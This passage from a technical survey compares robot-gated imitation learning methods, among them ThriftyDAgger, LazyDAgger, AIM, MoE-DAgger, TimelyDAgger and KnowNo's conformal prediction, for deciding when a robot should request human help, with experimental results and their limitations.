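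*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the policy, an ensemble of networks, act only if the variance of the networks' actions is below one threshold and the squared distance between their average action and the expert's action is below another. The second test is SafeDAgger's criterion applied to the expert's real action, so it needs an action from the expert at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes of EnsembleDAgger, its baseline. A person who supplies actions continuously has no time for anything else, so only the variance test can serve as a request for help.

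The variance test also worked better than the distance test. Menda and colleagues compared them using ten networks on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance upright. They adjusted the thresholds so that both tests let the policy act in an equal share of all possible states. The variance test allowed states around those in the training data, while the distance test allowed scattered states, including regions where the policy and the expert agreed by chance.

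Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous assumes that experts avoid states close to failure, so a state unlike those in the demonstrations is more likely to be close to failure. Menda and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for a car that must avoid a wall. It is wrong for a robot sliding a ring over a peg, because attempts fail at the step where the ring must pass over the peg with little room for error, and every demonstration includes that step, which makes it as familiar to the robot as any other.

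### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget for help

ThriftyDAgger, an algorithm by Hoque and colleagues, adds a second score to novelty. Novelty is the variance among the actions predicted by five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations. An action has several components (movement along each axis, rotation, opening or closing the gripper), so the algorithm averages the variances of the components.

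The second score is an estimate of the chance that the policy will fail from here, even in a familiar state. It starts from a value function

Q(s, a) = E[ 1_G(s₀) + γ·1_G(s₁) + γ²·1_G(s₂) + … ],

where s₀ is the current state s, the later states are those that follow when the robot takes action a and then continues with its policy, 1_G equals 1 if a state meets the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount set at 0.9999. The attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal, so the sum has at most one term that is not zero. Risk is then

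Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂ is a network's estimate of Q. If the policy is certain to finish in 50 steps, Q is 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.995, and the risk is 0.005. If it would finish in half of its attempts, the risk is about 0.5.

The computer trains Q̂ on a target for each recorded step. The target is 1 if the state meets the goal, and otherwise 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state. Over many updates, information about success spreads backwards from the end of the task. The estimate must track the current policy, which keeps changing, so in simulation the robot also makes ten unassisted attempts every 2,000 steps. Some fail, and the network learns from them where the policy gets stuck. This makes the risk score harder to train than the novelty score on a physical robot, where the failures are real.

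The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. A person gives 30 demonstrations, and the computer fits the five networks to them.
2. The policy makes attempts without help, and the computer trains Q̂ on these and the demonstrations and sets the thresholds.
3. The robot works until novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, then requests help.
4. The person acts until the robot's risk is low and its proposed actions are close to the person's, a stricter condition than the one for requesting help.
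5. After each attempt, the computer retrains the policy on the person's actions and Q̂ on all the data, and recalculates the thresholds.

The supervisor chooses a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help, and the computer converts it into thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over all the states that the policy has visited. If there are 10,000 such states, the 100 most novel exceed the novelty threshold and the 100 riskiest exceed the risk threshold.

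The two lists are separate, so the budget applies to each signal and not to their sum. If no state appears in both lists, the robot would request help in 200 of the 10,000 states, or 2 per cent. Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk, or 1.94 per cent together. They reasonably describe each rate as approximately within the budget, but a supervisor who expected a total of 1 per cent would receive almost twice as many requests. Sorting has an advantage for the risk score because only the order of the states matters. Q̂ can be badly wrong about the probability of success and still work, provided it ranks the dangerous states as the riskiest.

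#### The ring and the peg

The main test used the task from the ring example, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a peg. A person corrected the arm with a keyboard. Each interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps, and the cloned policy received 45 demonstrations to make up for having no corrections. The comparison included LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger that keeps the person in control for longer. The counts of human actions below include the demonstrations.

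| Method | Interventions in training | Human actions in total | Success without a person | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | 4,004 | 24/100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 4,227 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 3,683 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 4,392 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 5,242 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
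| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 3,623 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 6,840 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

SafeDAgger interrupted the person 334 times and produced a policy no better than behavior cloning. Removing either the novelty or the risk signal from ThriftyDAgger reduced its autonomous success rate from 73 per cent to 49 per cent, which supports the argument that the two signals detect different states. In the trials, for example, ThriftyDAgger marked a ring wedged against the side of the peg as risky, and marked states as novel when they were far from anything the supervisor would produce.

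The last column tests the gate more directly because the robot could still request help after training. With risk as its only signal, the robot requested help about once in three successful attempts and completed 12 of 20. The risk estimate is reliable only near states on which Q̂ has trained, so it may be too low when the robot is in an unfamiliar position. ThriftyDAgger therefore lets novelty trigger a request regardless of the risk score.

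ThriftyDAgger even outperformed HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene. The gap was 16 points, more than chance would usually produce in 100 test attempts. But ThriftyDAgger's policy also learned from more human data. Its supervisor supplied 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or 42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for HG-DAgger. The average intervention lasted about 49 actions with ThriftyDAgger, 14 with HG-DAgger and 5 with SafeDAgger. A budget of 1 per cent limits how often the robot asks for help, but the person may then stay in control for a long time.

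More data can't fully explain ThriftyDAgger's advantage, since the version without novelty detection used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse. But no other method in the comparison had as many human actions as ThriftyDAgger, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better timing. Hoque and colleagues defend the larger number of human actions for settings where switching between tasks takes the person a long time. The simulator paused while it waited for the person's key press, so a late response had no consequences.

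#### Routing a cable

The physical trial used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy received only 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and a person corrected the robot using the robot's own hand controllers. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of practice, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the cloned policy in none. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15.

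The two methods required nearly equal human effort, with 27 interventions and 1,728 human actions for ThriftyDAgger and 31 interventions and 1,682 actions for HG-DAgger. The difference of two successes is too small to rank the methods, but it suggests that a computed gate can time interventions about as usefully as a person watching the robot. The software kept the robot from moving into the pegs, so even an unassisted failure could do little damage.

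On a harder simulated task, stacking one block on another, HG-DAgger succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts, ThriftyDAgger in 52, ThriftyDAgger without its novelty check in 8, and SafeDAgger in 3. Across the three tasks, ThriftyDAgger performed about as well as HG-DAgger, and sometimes better, without needing a person to watch the robot. It clearly outperformed the earlier robot-gated methods.

### Uncertainty from a diffusion policy

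Training five networks instead of one takes a lot of compute when the policy is large. Diffusion policies offer another way to estimate uncertainty. They start with a random action and repeatedly remove the part that their network identifies as noise, until a usable action remains. In *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025) use this network to decide when the robot should ask for help, without training anything else.

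Their method applies when actions are target positions for the robot's hand. The computer samples many positions close to the hand and runs each through the network, which outputs an arrow pointing towards where the policy would move the hand next. The policy has a clear target if the arrows all point the same way, but not if they point in several directions.

The computer sorts the arrows into groups by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions, then calculates

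Uncertainty = D + α·Var,

where D is the average of one minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of groups, Var is the spread within the groups, and α is a small constant. When there is one group, D is 0. When two groups point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and D is 2. The robot requests help when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores on recordings held back from training.

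Grouping the outputs matters because people often do the same task in different ways. In a cup-stacking test, plain output variance, which ignores the grouping, was highest while the robot approached the first cup, which it did without trouble, and low while it was failing to insert one cup into the other. During insertion the outputs had split into two tight groups, so the spread within each group was small, but D measures the split directly.

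In simulation, He and colleagues counted the steps a person had to supply for the robot to succeed every time. Cup stacking took about 148 steps in total, of which a person supplied 5.4 on average with their method, 21.2 with ThriftyDAgger and 32.0 with *Diff-DAgger* (2024), which applies the policy's training loss to the actions it proposes and treats a high loss as a sign of unfamiliarity. When the robot had to lift objects it had never seen, a person supplied 16.9 steps with their method, 30.2 with Diff-DAgger and 33.5 with ThriftyDAgger. The comparison with Diff-DAgger is cleaner because both methods use diffusion policies. ThriftyDAgger's underlying policy was weaker, so part of its extra help made up for poorer control and is weak evidence about its gate.

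On a physical robot, the method asked for help in about 8 per cent of time steps across four tasks, and all attempts succeeded. On one lifting task, training on 80 human-controlled steps also raised the policy's success rate on new objects from 16 to 63 per cent, while training on 132 steps of complete demonstrations raised it to 31 per cent.

The signal also detects uncertainty about what the person wants, which neither novelty nor risk is designed to find. In one simulated task, the robot had to open one of three drawers. The policy could open a drawer every time, but its observations didn't indicate which one the person wanted. The arrows pointed towards different drawers, and the robot requested help when it had to choose. Once the operator had steered it towards the right one, it finished alone.

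The uncertainty estimate depends on how far from the robot's hand the computer samples. At the best radius, fine-tuning on the simulated lifting task used 20 human steps and reached 63 per cent success. At a fifth of that radius it used 60 steps and reached 46 per cent, and at twice the radius it used 46 steps and reached 53 per cent. He et al. also expect the method to fail under extreme changes, such as a completely different background, and the method doesn't show the operator why the robot is uncertain.

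### Learning that has stalled

All of these scores describe the robot's present situation. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduces SPARQ, a method that instead tracks whether the robot is improving. During reinforcement learning, the robot requests help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can make only a fixed number of requests and must wait between them.

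SPARQ was tested on a simulated arm that picked up a cube, with a program in place of the human. Without help, the robot succeeded 61 per cent of the time after 50,000 steps. With SPARQ it succeeded every time and used 13.2 per cent of its budget. A robot that asked constantly did equally well but used 26.6 per cent, while one that asked at random matched them both with 12.6 per cent.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the tie to the simplicity of the task, in which help at almost any moment is useful. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks, but that remains to be tested. The signal can show that training has stalled, but not which moment of the task causes the trouble or whether the next movement will knock a cup off the table. However, because the signal depends on results, a robot that fails in the same way a hundred times will still trigger it, even if the robot shows no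 sign of uncertainty.

### Learning when an expert would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which uses the same signal as SafeDAgger, the difference between the robot's action and the expert's. AIM learns this signal differently, by training a network to give a high score to an action that would make an expert intervene.

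The expert first watches one or two attempts and corrects them. For each corrected state, the computer trains the score of the expert's action towards −1. If the current policy's action in that state differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance, the computer trains the score of the policy's action towards +1. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions receive a +1, and the scores fall in states that the robot has mastered.

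An additional training rule ties the score of each state to the scores of the states that can follow it. This spreads high scores back to earlier states, as Q̂ does with success, so the robot can request help before it reaches the state where it would go wrong. Without this rule, the success rate in a simulated driving task fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

In that task, a car had to drive through heavy traffic to its destination, and Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of expert involvement.

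| Method | Success in driving | Success in a grid-world navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 63% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% |
| Behaviour cloning | 33% | 1% |
| The expert itself | 84% | 78% |

The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one counts the expert's attention. Cai and colleagues counted every step that the expert watched, so in the driving task HG-DAgger's policy trained on about 900 expert actions and AIM's on about 1,900. This is a fair way to measure a supervisor's time, but it gave HG-DAgger's policy less training data.

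A larger reservation is that the expert was a neural network. During the opening attempts, it intervened whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than the tolerance, which is the same rule that defines AIM's +1 labels. The experiment therefore shows that AIM can learn the kind of consistent rule it was designed to learn. Human supervisors are less consistent, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people.

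### Comparing gates on the same recordings

In most of these comparisons, each gate collects its own data with its own policy, so a good result may come from the gate, the policy or the amount of human help. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang et al., 2026) compared the gates alone by running them on the same recordings. A robot arm tried to push a cube along a lower shelf 50 times and along an upper shelf 50 times, with no interventions, and failed 65 times. It collided with something in 7 of the failures, never touched the cube in 23, and pushed the cube but stopped short of the line in 35.

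Each gate then selected 25 attempts from each shelf and, for each one, the moment when it would first have requested help. A request earned credit only if the attempt failed and the request came within the period that Heo and colleagues had set in advance for that type of failure. For example, a request made after a collision had started earned no credit.

Heo and colleagues' gate depends on the structure of their policy, which has five parts, one each for approaching, aligning, pushing, withdrawing and returning home. A component called a router gives each part a weight, and the robot's action is the weighted combination. The entropy of the weights is high when they are spread over several parts, which can happen when the robot is confused but also during a normal change of phase. A router that puts 47.5 per cent of the weight on approaching and 47.5 per cent on aligning has the same entropy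 as one that puts the same weights on approaching and returning home, but only the second is a reason to worry.

MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy for up to 1.5 seconds while the weight shifts from one phase to the next. The robot requests help if the entropy stays high in any other situation, if the shift takes too long, or if the router keeps favouring an earlier phase.

The other gates had no information about phases. One measured the spread among three separately trained policies. Another measured how much the policy's predictions for the same moment differed. Several such predictions exist because the policy predicts its movements 1.5 seconds ahead and makes a new prediction at every step. The last used the entropy alone. The final column below shows each policy's success after retraining on corrections that the gate had requested, with about two minutes of human control for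 each shelf.

| Gate | Well-timed requests, of 50 | Collisions and missed contacts caught, of 30 | Partial pushes caught, of 35 | Success after retraining, lower and upper shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-DAgger | 40 | 28 | 12 | 84%, 78% |
| Successive predictions differ | 36 | 25 | 11 | 82%, 72% |
| Three policies differ | 30 | 20 | 10 | 84%, 68% |
| Router entropy alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 62%, 52% |

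Entropy alone was almost useless because it triggered the first requests for help at ordinary changes of phase. Using the order of the phases as well fixed this. However, MoE-DAgger's lead over the gate that compares successive predictions is uncertain. The difference in success after retraining was 2 points on one shelf and 6 on the other, and both confidence intervals include zero. MoE-DAgger's gate also requires someone to label the phases of every demonstration by hand, which Heo and colleagues did not count in the two minutes.

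The good result for successive predictions conflicts with an earlier one. In the cup-stacking task, He and colleagues tried Sentinel, which also measures whether a policy's predictions stay consistent over time. It raised false alarms whenever the robot reversed direction, such as when it reached down and then lifted, and its warnings came too late to stop the robot from knocking over a cup. The pushing task also involves reversals, so the results may differ because the methods measure consistency differently, or because a delay leads to failure sooner in one task than in the other.

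When a person watched and decided when to take over, with the same amount of control time, the retrained policy succeeded 72 per cent of the time on the lower shelf and 68 per cent on the upper. The three better gates did at least as well, which agrees with ThriftyDAgger's results. But Heo and colleagues collected only one set of corrections for each method, so chance could account for some of the differences.

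### Confident and wrong

The most worrying result in the table is that every gate missed about two thirds or more of the partial pushes, which were the most common failure. A robot that stops the cube a centimetre short of the line has made all the usual movements in the usual order. Its networks agree, its successive predictions match and its router passes smoothly to the next phase. The policy's uncertainty is probably low even though its action is wrong.

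Uncertainty scores can be low even when the robot is about to make a mistake, because they measure how firmly the training data determine an action, and the data can firmly determine a bad one. The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same demonstrations and use images from the same cameras. If those images don't show that a cube is short of its target line, all the networks can wrongly agree to withdraw. In a traffic example from Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert judged that an intervention was necessary, but the variance across the networks stayed below the threshold. Kelly and colleagues' simulated car also occasionally collided when it started in states with low doubt scores.

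Signals based on results, or on what an expert would do, have a better chance of detecting failures in familiar situations. ThriftyDAgger's risk score can be high for a wedged ring even when all five networks agree, because earlier attempts from similar positions failed. AIM's score can be high in a familiar state if the policy's action there still differs from the expert's. SPARQ's signal responds to persistent failures, but only after they have held back learning. The diffusion method catches some failures, such as the failed cup insertion, because the policy's outputs split between two options. If a diffusion policy settled on a single wrong option, its arrows would all point the same way and the score would stay low.

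These signals can detect a failure only if there is already evidence of it. Q̂ must have been trained on attempts that failed in a similar place, and AIM's data must include a state where the expert acted differently from the robot. Neither novelty nor risk detects the first occurrence of a failure in a state that looks ordinary, because novelty covers situations the robot has never seen and risk covers failures it has already seen.

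In that case, a designer can check the outcome instead of the policy. ThriftyDAgger already assumes a test for whether the robot has reached its goal. A test for whether the cube has crossed the line would have caught all 35 partial pushes, but only at the end of each attempt. In that task, the delay means one more push, but a check at the end doesn't help when the first failure breaks something.

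## Choosing the threshold and the moment of the handover

A gate turns a warning score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The simplest gate uses a single threshold, so the person takes over when the score rises above it and the policy resumes when the score falls below it. SafeDAgger works this way. Its classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the person has control while that number is at least 0.5.

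Suppose the ring is drifting towards the side of the peg, and the classifier's outputs over five steps are 0.47, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48. The person takes over at the second step, the policy at the third, the person again at the fourth and the policy again at the fifth. Two separate actions are too few to level the ring, and the differences between the outputs may be no larger than the classifier's error. Control could switch back and forth even with a perfect classifier. The person's first action could bring the ring just inside the safe region, where the policy would resume with the same weakness that caused the drift, and the ring would drift out again.

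### A stricter test for handing control back

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) kept SafeDAgger's way of requesting help but changed how an intervention ends. While the person is in control, the computer can compare their action directly with the one the policy proposes for the same state, so it doesn't need a classifier to predict the difference. The policy resumes only when the difference is below a second threshold, β_R, which is smaller than β_H, the threshold for handing control to the person.

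In two of LazyDAgger's three simulated locomotion tasks, β_R was a tenth of β_H, and in the third it was half. If β_H is 0.005 and β_R is 0.0005, a difference of 0.002 is too small to start an intervention and too large to end one. Control engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a hysteresis band. A thermostat uses one when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions during an intervention, so that the recorded data covers more of the states near where the robot needed help.

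Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger and other methods on three tasks, which involved a simulated cheetah, two-legged walker and four-legged ant. A trained policy stood in for the human supervisor, and transfers of control were counted in both directions. LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer transfers than SafeDAgger on the three tasks respectively, and its policies did at least as well as those of every other method. Its interventions were longer, though, and in the ant task the supervisor supplied many more actions than with SafeDAgger. Whether fewer but longer interventions save a person's time depends on how long each switch takes.

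A trial with a real robot and a human supervisor tested LazyDAgger's switching rule separately from its other changes. The robot had to smooth a crumpled square of fabric, align its corners with the camera's view and fold it into a triangle. When it requested help, the person clicked and dragged on an image of the fabric to show the next pull. The policy was trained on 20 demonstrations and did not learn during the trial. Without help, the robot failed all ten attempts. With SafeDAgger's switching rule it succeeded in 2 of 10, with 53 transfers of control and 34 human actions. With LazyDAgger's rule it succeeded in 8 of 10, with 21 transfers and 43 human actions. SafeDAgger's rule often returned control to the robot before the person had finished the difficult step, and five of its attempts reached the move limit.

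The two thresholds were equal in this trial, so the improvement came from comparing the policy with the person's real action, not from the hysteresis band. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot did not request help when its action was far from the right one, and a better rule for returning control would not have prevented them.

Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error. They started both at a level that marked about 20 per cent of the initial data as unsafe, then raised β_H and lowered β_R until the balance looked right. Each new pair of values required another run, and when the supervisor is human, each run takes up time that the method is meant to save.

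### Timing the request

The threshold for requesting help also determines what the person's recording contains, as a driver's timing does in human-gated learning. For example, a robot may have learned to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and push the connector into a board that was always in the same place. If someone then moves the board, only the insertion needs new data. A person who takes over early spends most of the recording picking up and passing the cable, while one who takes over after the connector has jammed doesn't record the approach that would have avoided the jam.

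Suppose a complete demonstration takes 150 actions, 50 of them for the insertion, and the robot needs help only with the insertion. With 600 actions, an expert can provide four complete demonstrations, which include 200 insertion actions. If the expert instead takes over just before the insertion, the same 600 actions cover 12 insertions.

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of takeover timing in a simulated drawer task in which an object lay in an unfamiliar pose. An expert program took over at one of six fixed steps, and they retrained a copy of the same policy on each of the six sets of recordings, using the same number of expert actions and the same training settings. The retrained policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time when the expert took over at the very start and 78 per cent when it took over at step 80.

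A real robot can't be told in advance that step 80 is the right one. TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues' method, estimates the moment from inside a VLA. One part of the VLA interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a long list of numbers, called features, to another part that generates the movement. The monitor uses these features. An unusual camera image can appear long before the robot needs help, while erratic actions may appear only after it has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that alarms based on the features fell in the desired period more often than alarms based on either the images or the actions.

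1. The computer runs the original demonstrations through the policy and stores the features for every observation.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these features vary most, and the computer keeps the leading ones.
3. For each new observation with features z, the computer calculates s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖, where μ is the average of the stored features, I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the directions kept in step 2.
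4. The computer takes the highest value of s in each of a separate set of successful attempts, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those maxima.

The score s measures how much of the new features the demonstrations' main directions cannot reproduce. Suppose there are only three features, and the demonstrations vary in the first two but hardly at all in the third. An observation that differs from the average by 3, −2 and 0.1 has a score of 0.1, because its large deviations are in the first two features. One that differs by 1, 1 and 4 has a score of 4.

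In TimelyDAgger, the expert completes the attempt after the robot requests help, so the method needs no second threshold for giving control back. It uses the first few expert actions to judge whether the request came at the right time. During those actions, the policy keeps computing its own actions, but the robot does not execute them.

- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the threshold should fall.
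- If the expert undoes nothing and acts much as the policy would have, the request probably came too early, and the threshold should rise.
- In any other case the threshold stays where it is.

The update is γ_new = γ·exp(−βy), where γ is the threshold, y is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers a threshold of 2.0 to about 1.81, and an early one raises it to about 2.21. A request counts as late if the expert has to reverse the robot's motion, even if the expert then agrees with the policy, since an expert who has backed the connector out may go on to do what the policy would do.

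Under this rule, only a completed intervention changes the threshold, so if the threshold is so high that the robot never requests help, the robot's failures will never lower it. Zhao and colleagues also call the reversal a heuristic cue. An expert who draws the arm back because the next stage of the task requires it could look much like one repairing a mistake.

#### Results with equal budgets

Zhao and colleagues built 11 variants of simulated manipulation tasks by moving, turning or replacing objects after the policy's initial training. They tested the VLA π0.5 on all 11 variants, and OpenVLA and X-VLA on two each, for 15 settings. Every method started from the same policy and received the same number of expert actions. The alternatives were complete demonstrations, Diff-DAgger, and a simulated human gate, in which a program took over when a preset sign of failure appeared. The table gives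 success without help after retraining, for four of the settings and averaged over all 15.

| Setting | Complete demonstrations | Imitated human gate | Diff-DAgger | TimelyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, StackCube-Green | 49% | 29% | 34% | 81% |
| π0.5, StackPyramid-Green | 50% | 47% | 46% | 53% |
| π0.5, PickPlane | 0% | 63% | 84% | 81% |
| X-VLA, StackCube-Green | 58% | 76% | 64% | 67% |
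| Average of 15 settings | 49% | 47% | 52% | 70% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success in 13 settings, with leads ranging from 3 points in the pyramid task to 32 in the first row. It trailed Diff-DAgger by 3 points in one other setting and the imitated human gate by 9 points in another.

The program imitating a human gate did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings. This is evidence against late takeover more than against human judgement, because the program waited for signs of failure, whereas an experienced supervisor often steps in earlier. Two other monitors, FIDeL and CRSAIL, detected failures almost as well as TimelyDAgger's monitor in many settings, and CRSAIL did slightly better in two. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain policies on the data those monitors would have gathered, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on TimelyDAgger's monitor.

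The paper also proposes judging recordings without retraining, by measuring the share of expert actions that fall within the part of the task the policy needed to learn and stay close to a good reference. In the first row of the table, that share was 88 per cent for TimelyDAgger and 49 per cent for complete demonstrations. In most settings a higher share went with higher success. But in the X-VLA setting, the shares for TimelyDAgger, complete demonstrations and the imitated human gate were all about 54 per cent, while success ranged from 58 to 76 per cent. The measure also requires someone to mark the relevant part of the task by hand.

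The physical test was the cable task, with the board at two new positions. TimelyDAgger's policy had the highest success rate at both, followed by the human-gated policy and then the policy trained on complete demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials for each method, so this result is weaker evidence than the simulations. The human gate beat complete demonstrations here, which fits the suspicion that the simulated human gate took over unusually late.

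### Conformal prediction

The thresholds described so far come from tuning, from feedback or, in ThriftyDAgger, from a budget for requests. The supervisor cannot tell from any of them how often the robot will proceed without help and make a mistake. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits this error rate, whatever model produces the scores.

Suppose a robot must choose its next step from a few options, and a model gives each option a probability. A person collects nine example situations, called the calibration set, and marks the correct option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model was surprised. Sorted, the nine scores might be

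0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62, 0.85.

The supervisor accepts an error level of 20 per cent, so the desired success rate is 0.8. The rule is to multiply this rate by one more than the number of examples, round up, and take the score at that position, counting from the smallest. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.62. In a new situation, the robot's prediction set contains every option whose score would be at most 0.62, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.38.

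This works because, if all ten situations come independently from the same source, the new situation's score is equally likely to hold any position when the ten scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The new score is no higher than the eighth-smallest of the other nine exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has an 8 in 10 chance. So the prediction set contains the correct option at least 80 per cent of the time. The calculation uses ten instead of nine because the ranking includes the new situation. Taking the seventh-smallest score, which is close to 80 per cent of nine, would give only 70 per cent.

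The argument doesn't assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model is often confident in the wrong option, the correct options in the calibration set have high scores, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow. With a poor model, the robot therefore asks for help more often, but the promised success rate doesn't fall. The number of calibration examples limits how low the supervisor can set the error level. With nine examples and a 5 per cent error level, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option. A 5 per cent level requires at least 19 examples.

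### A planner that asks when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps, labels them A to D, and adds E for an option not listed. The model then gives each letter a probability. Comparing letters instead of sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more words.

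With the threshold above, if the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.42 to the metal one, both stay in the prediction set and the robot asks the person to choose. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot acts. The robot also asks when the set is empty. If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the task can fail only when a prediction set omits the correct option, so the bound on the probability of such an omission also bounds the probability of task failure.

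The threshold has to be set differently for a plan with several steps. Each action changes what the robot faces next, so the situations are no longer independent. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by its worst step, so a threshold that covers that step also covers the others.

In a test of this version, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model had information about only some of them. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, KnowNo succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent for a robot that always took its most probable option. The robot requested help in 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their combined probability reached a fixed total, succeeded in 72 per cent of trials but requested help in 72 per cent of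 steps.

These help rates are high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. They also show that the guarantee is easy to satisfy, since a robot that asked about everything would satisfy it. Another language model, GPT-3.5, favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. In a kitchen task its plans still met the 85 per cent target, but the robot requested help in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent with the original model.

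In the same kitchen task, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76 per cent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any step it selects, that the objects in view are described correctly, and that the person answers faithfully. A wrong answer like the one the Waymo car received in Austin would invalidate the guarantee, even with a well-chosen threshold.

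### Ambiguity and inability

Asking which hole the person meant doesn't help if the robot cannot insert the block. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to this case by calibrating the planner and the movement policy together. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, generates the options from what the policy would actually do.

1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements from the current camera images.
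2. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show next, works out the outcome of each.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, and the computer merges the sentences that mean the same thing.
4. A second vision-language model gives a probability to each description and to "none of the above".
5. Conformal prediction discards the options below the threshold.

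If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question in words and repeats the check with the clarified instruction. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take control and correct it. A small additional network then learns from the correction how to adjust the original policy's actions.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the policy's samples include both holes, asking "left or right?" resolves the ambiguity. If all ten samples go to the right, a model that sees only these outcomes may choose the right-hand hole with great confidence, although the person could be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the person might want, with a probability for each, then rate the options under each possibility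 and combine the results. If left and right are equally likely, the right-hand hole and "none of the above" each get about half the probability. The robot then asks, and if the person answers "left", the robot needs a correction.

Calibration used 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85 per cent. In the main test, a robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. Under the ambiguous instructions, the policy alone succeeded in 35 per cent of trials. An earlier method that used a vision-language model without calibration succeeded in 50 per cent and carried out a wrong movement in 40 per cent. The calibrated method succeeded in 65 per cent and carried out a wrong movement in 10 per cent.

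After the robot was trained on the corrections, its success rate rose to 80 per cent under ambiguous instructions and to 85 per cent across both kinds of instruction. Wrong movements also rose, from 10 to 20 per cent of the ambiguous trials, while requests for correction fell to zero. Each change amounts to only a few trials, but together they show that a robot can become more capable and yet more often fail to ask when it should.

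The method also needed less physical help. In the cup task a person supplied 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent for HG-DAgger and 16 per cent for EnsembleDAgger. In a block-insertion task the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken clarification as a single step of human control, which understates the human effort their method needs, because reading and answering a question takes much longer than one controller movement.

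### Where the guarantee stops

Conformal prediction guarantees only an average across all instructions. If half of the instructions are clear and half ambiguous, the robot can meet a target of 85 per cent by keeping the correct option 95 per cent of the time in the first group and 75 per cent in the second. A supervisor who deals mostly with ambiguous instructions will see a rate closer to 75 per cent.

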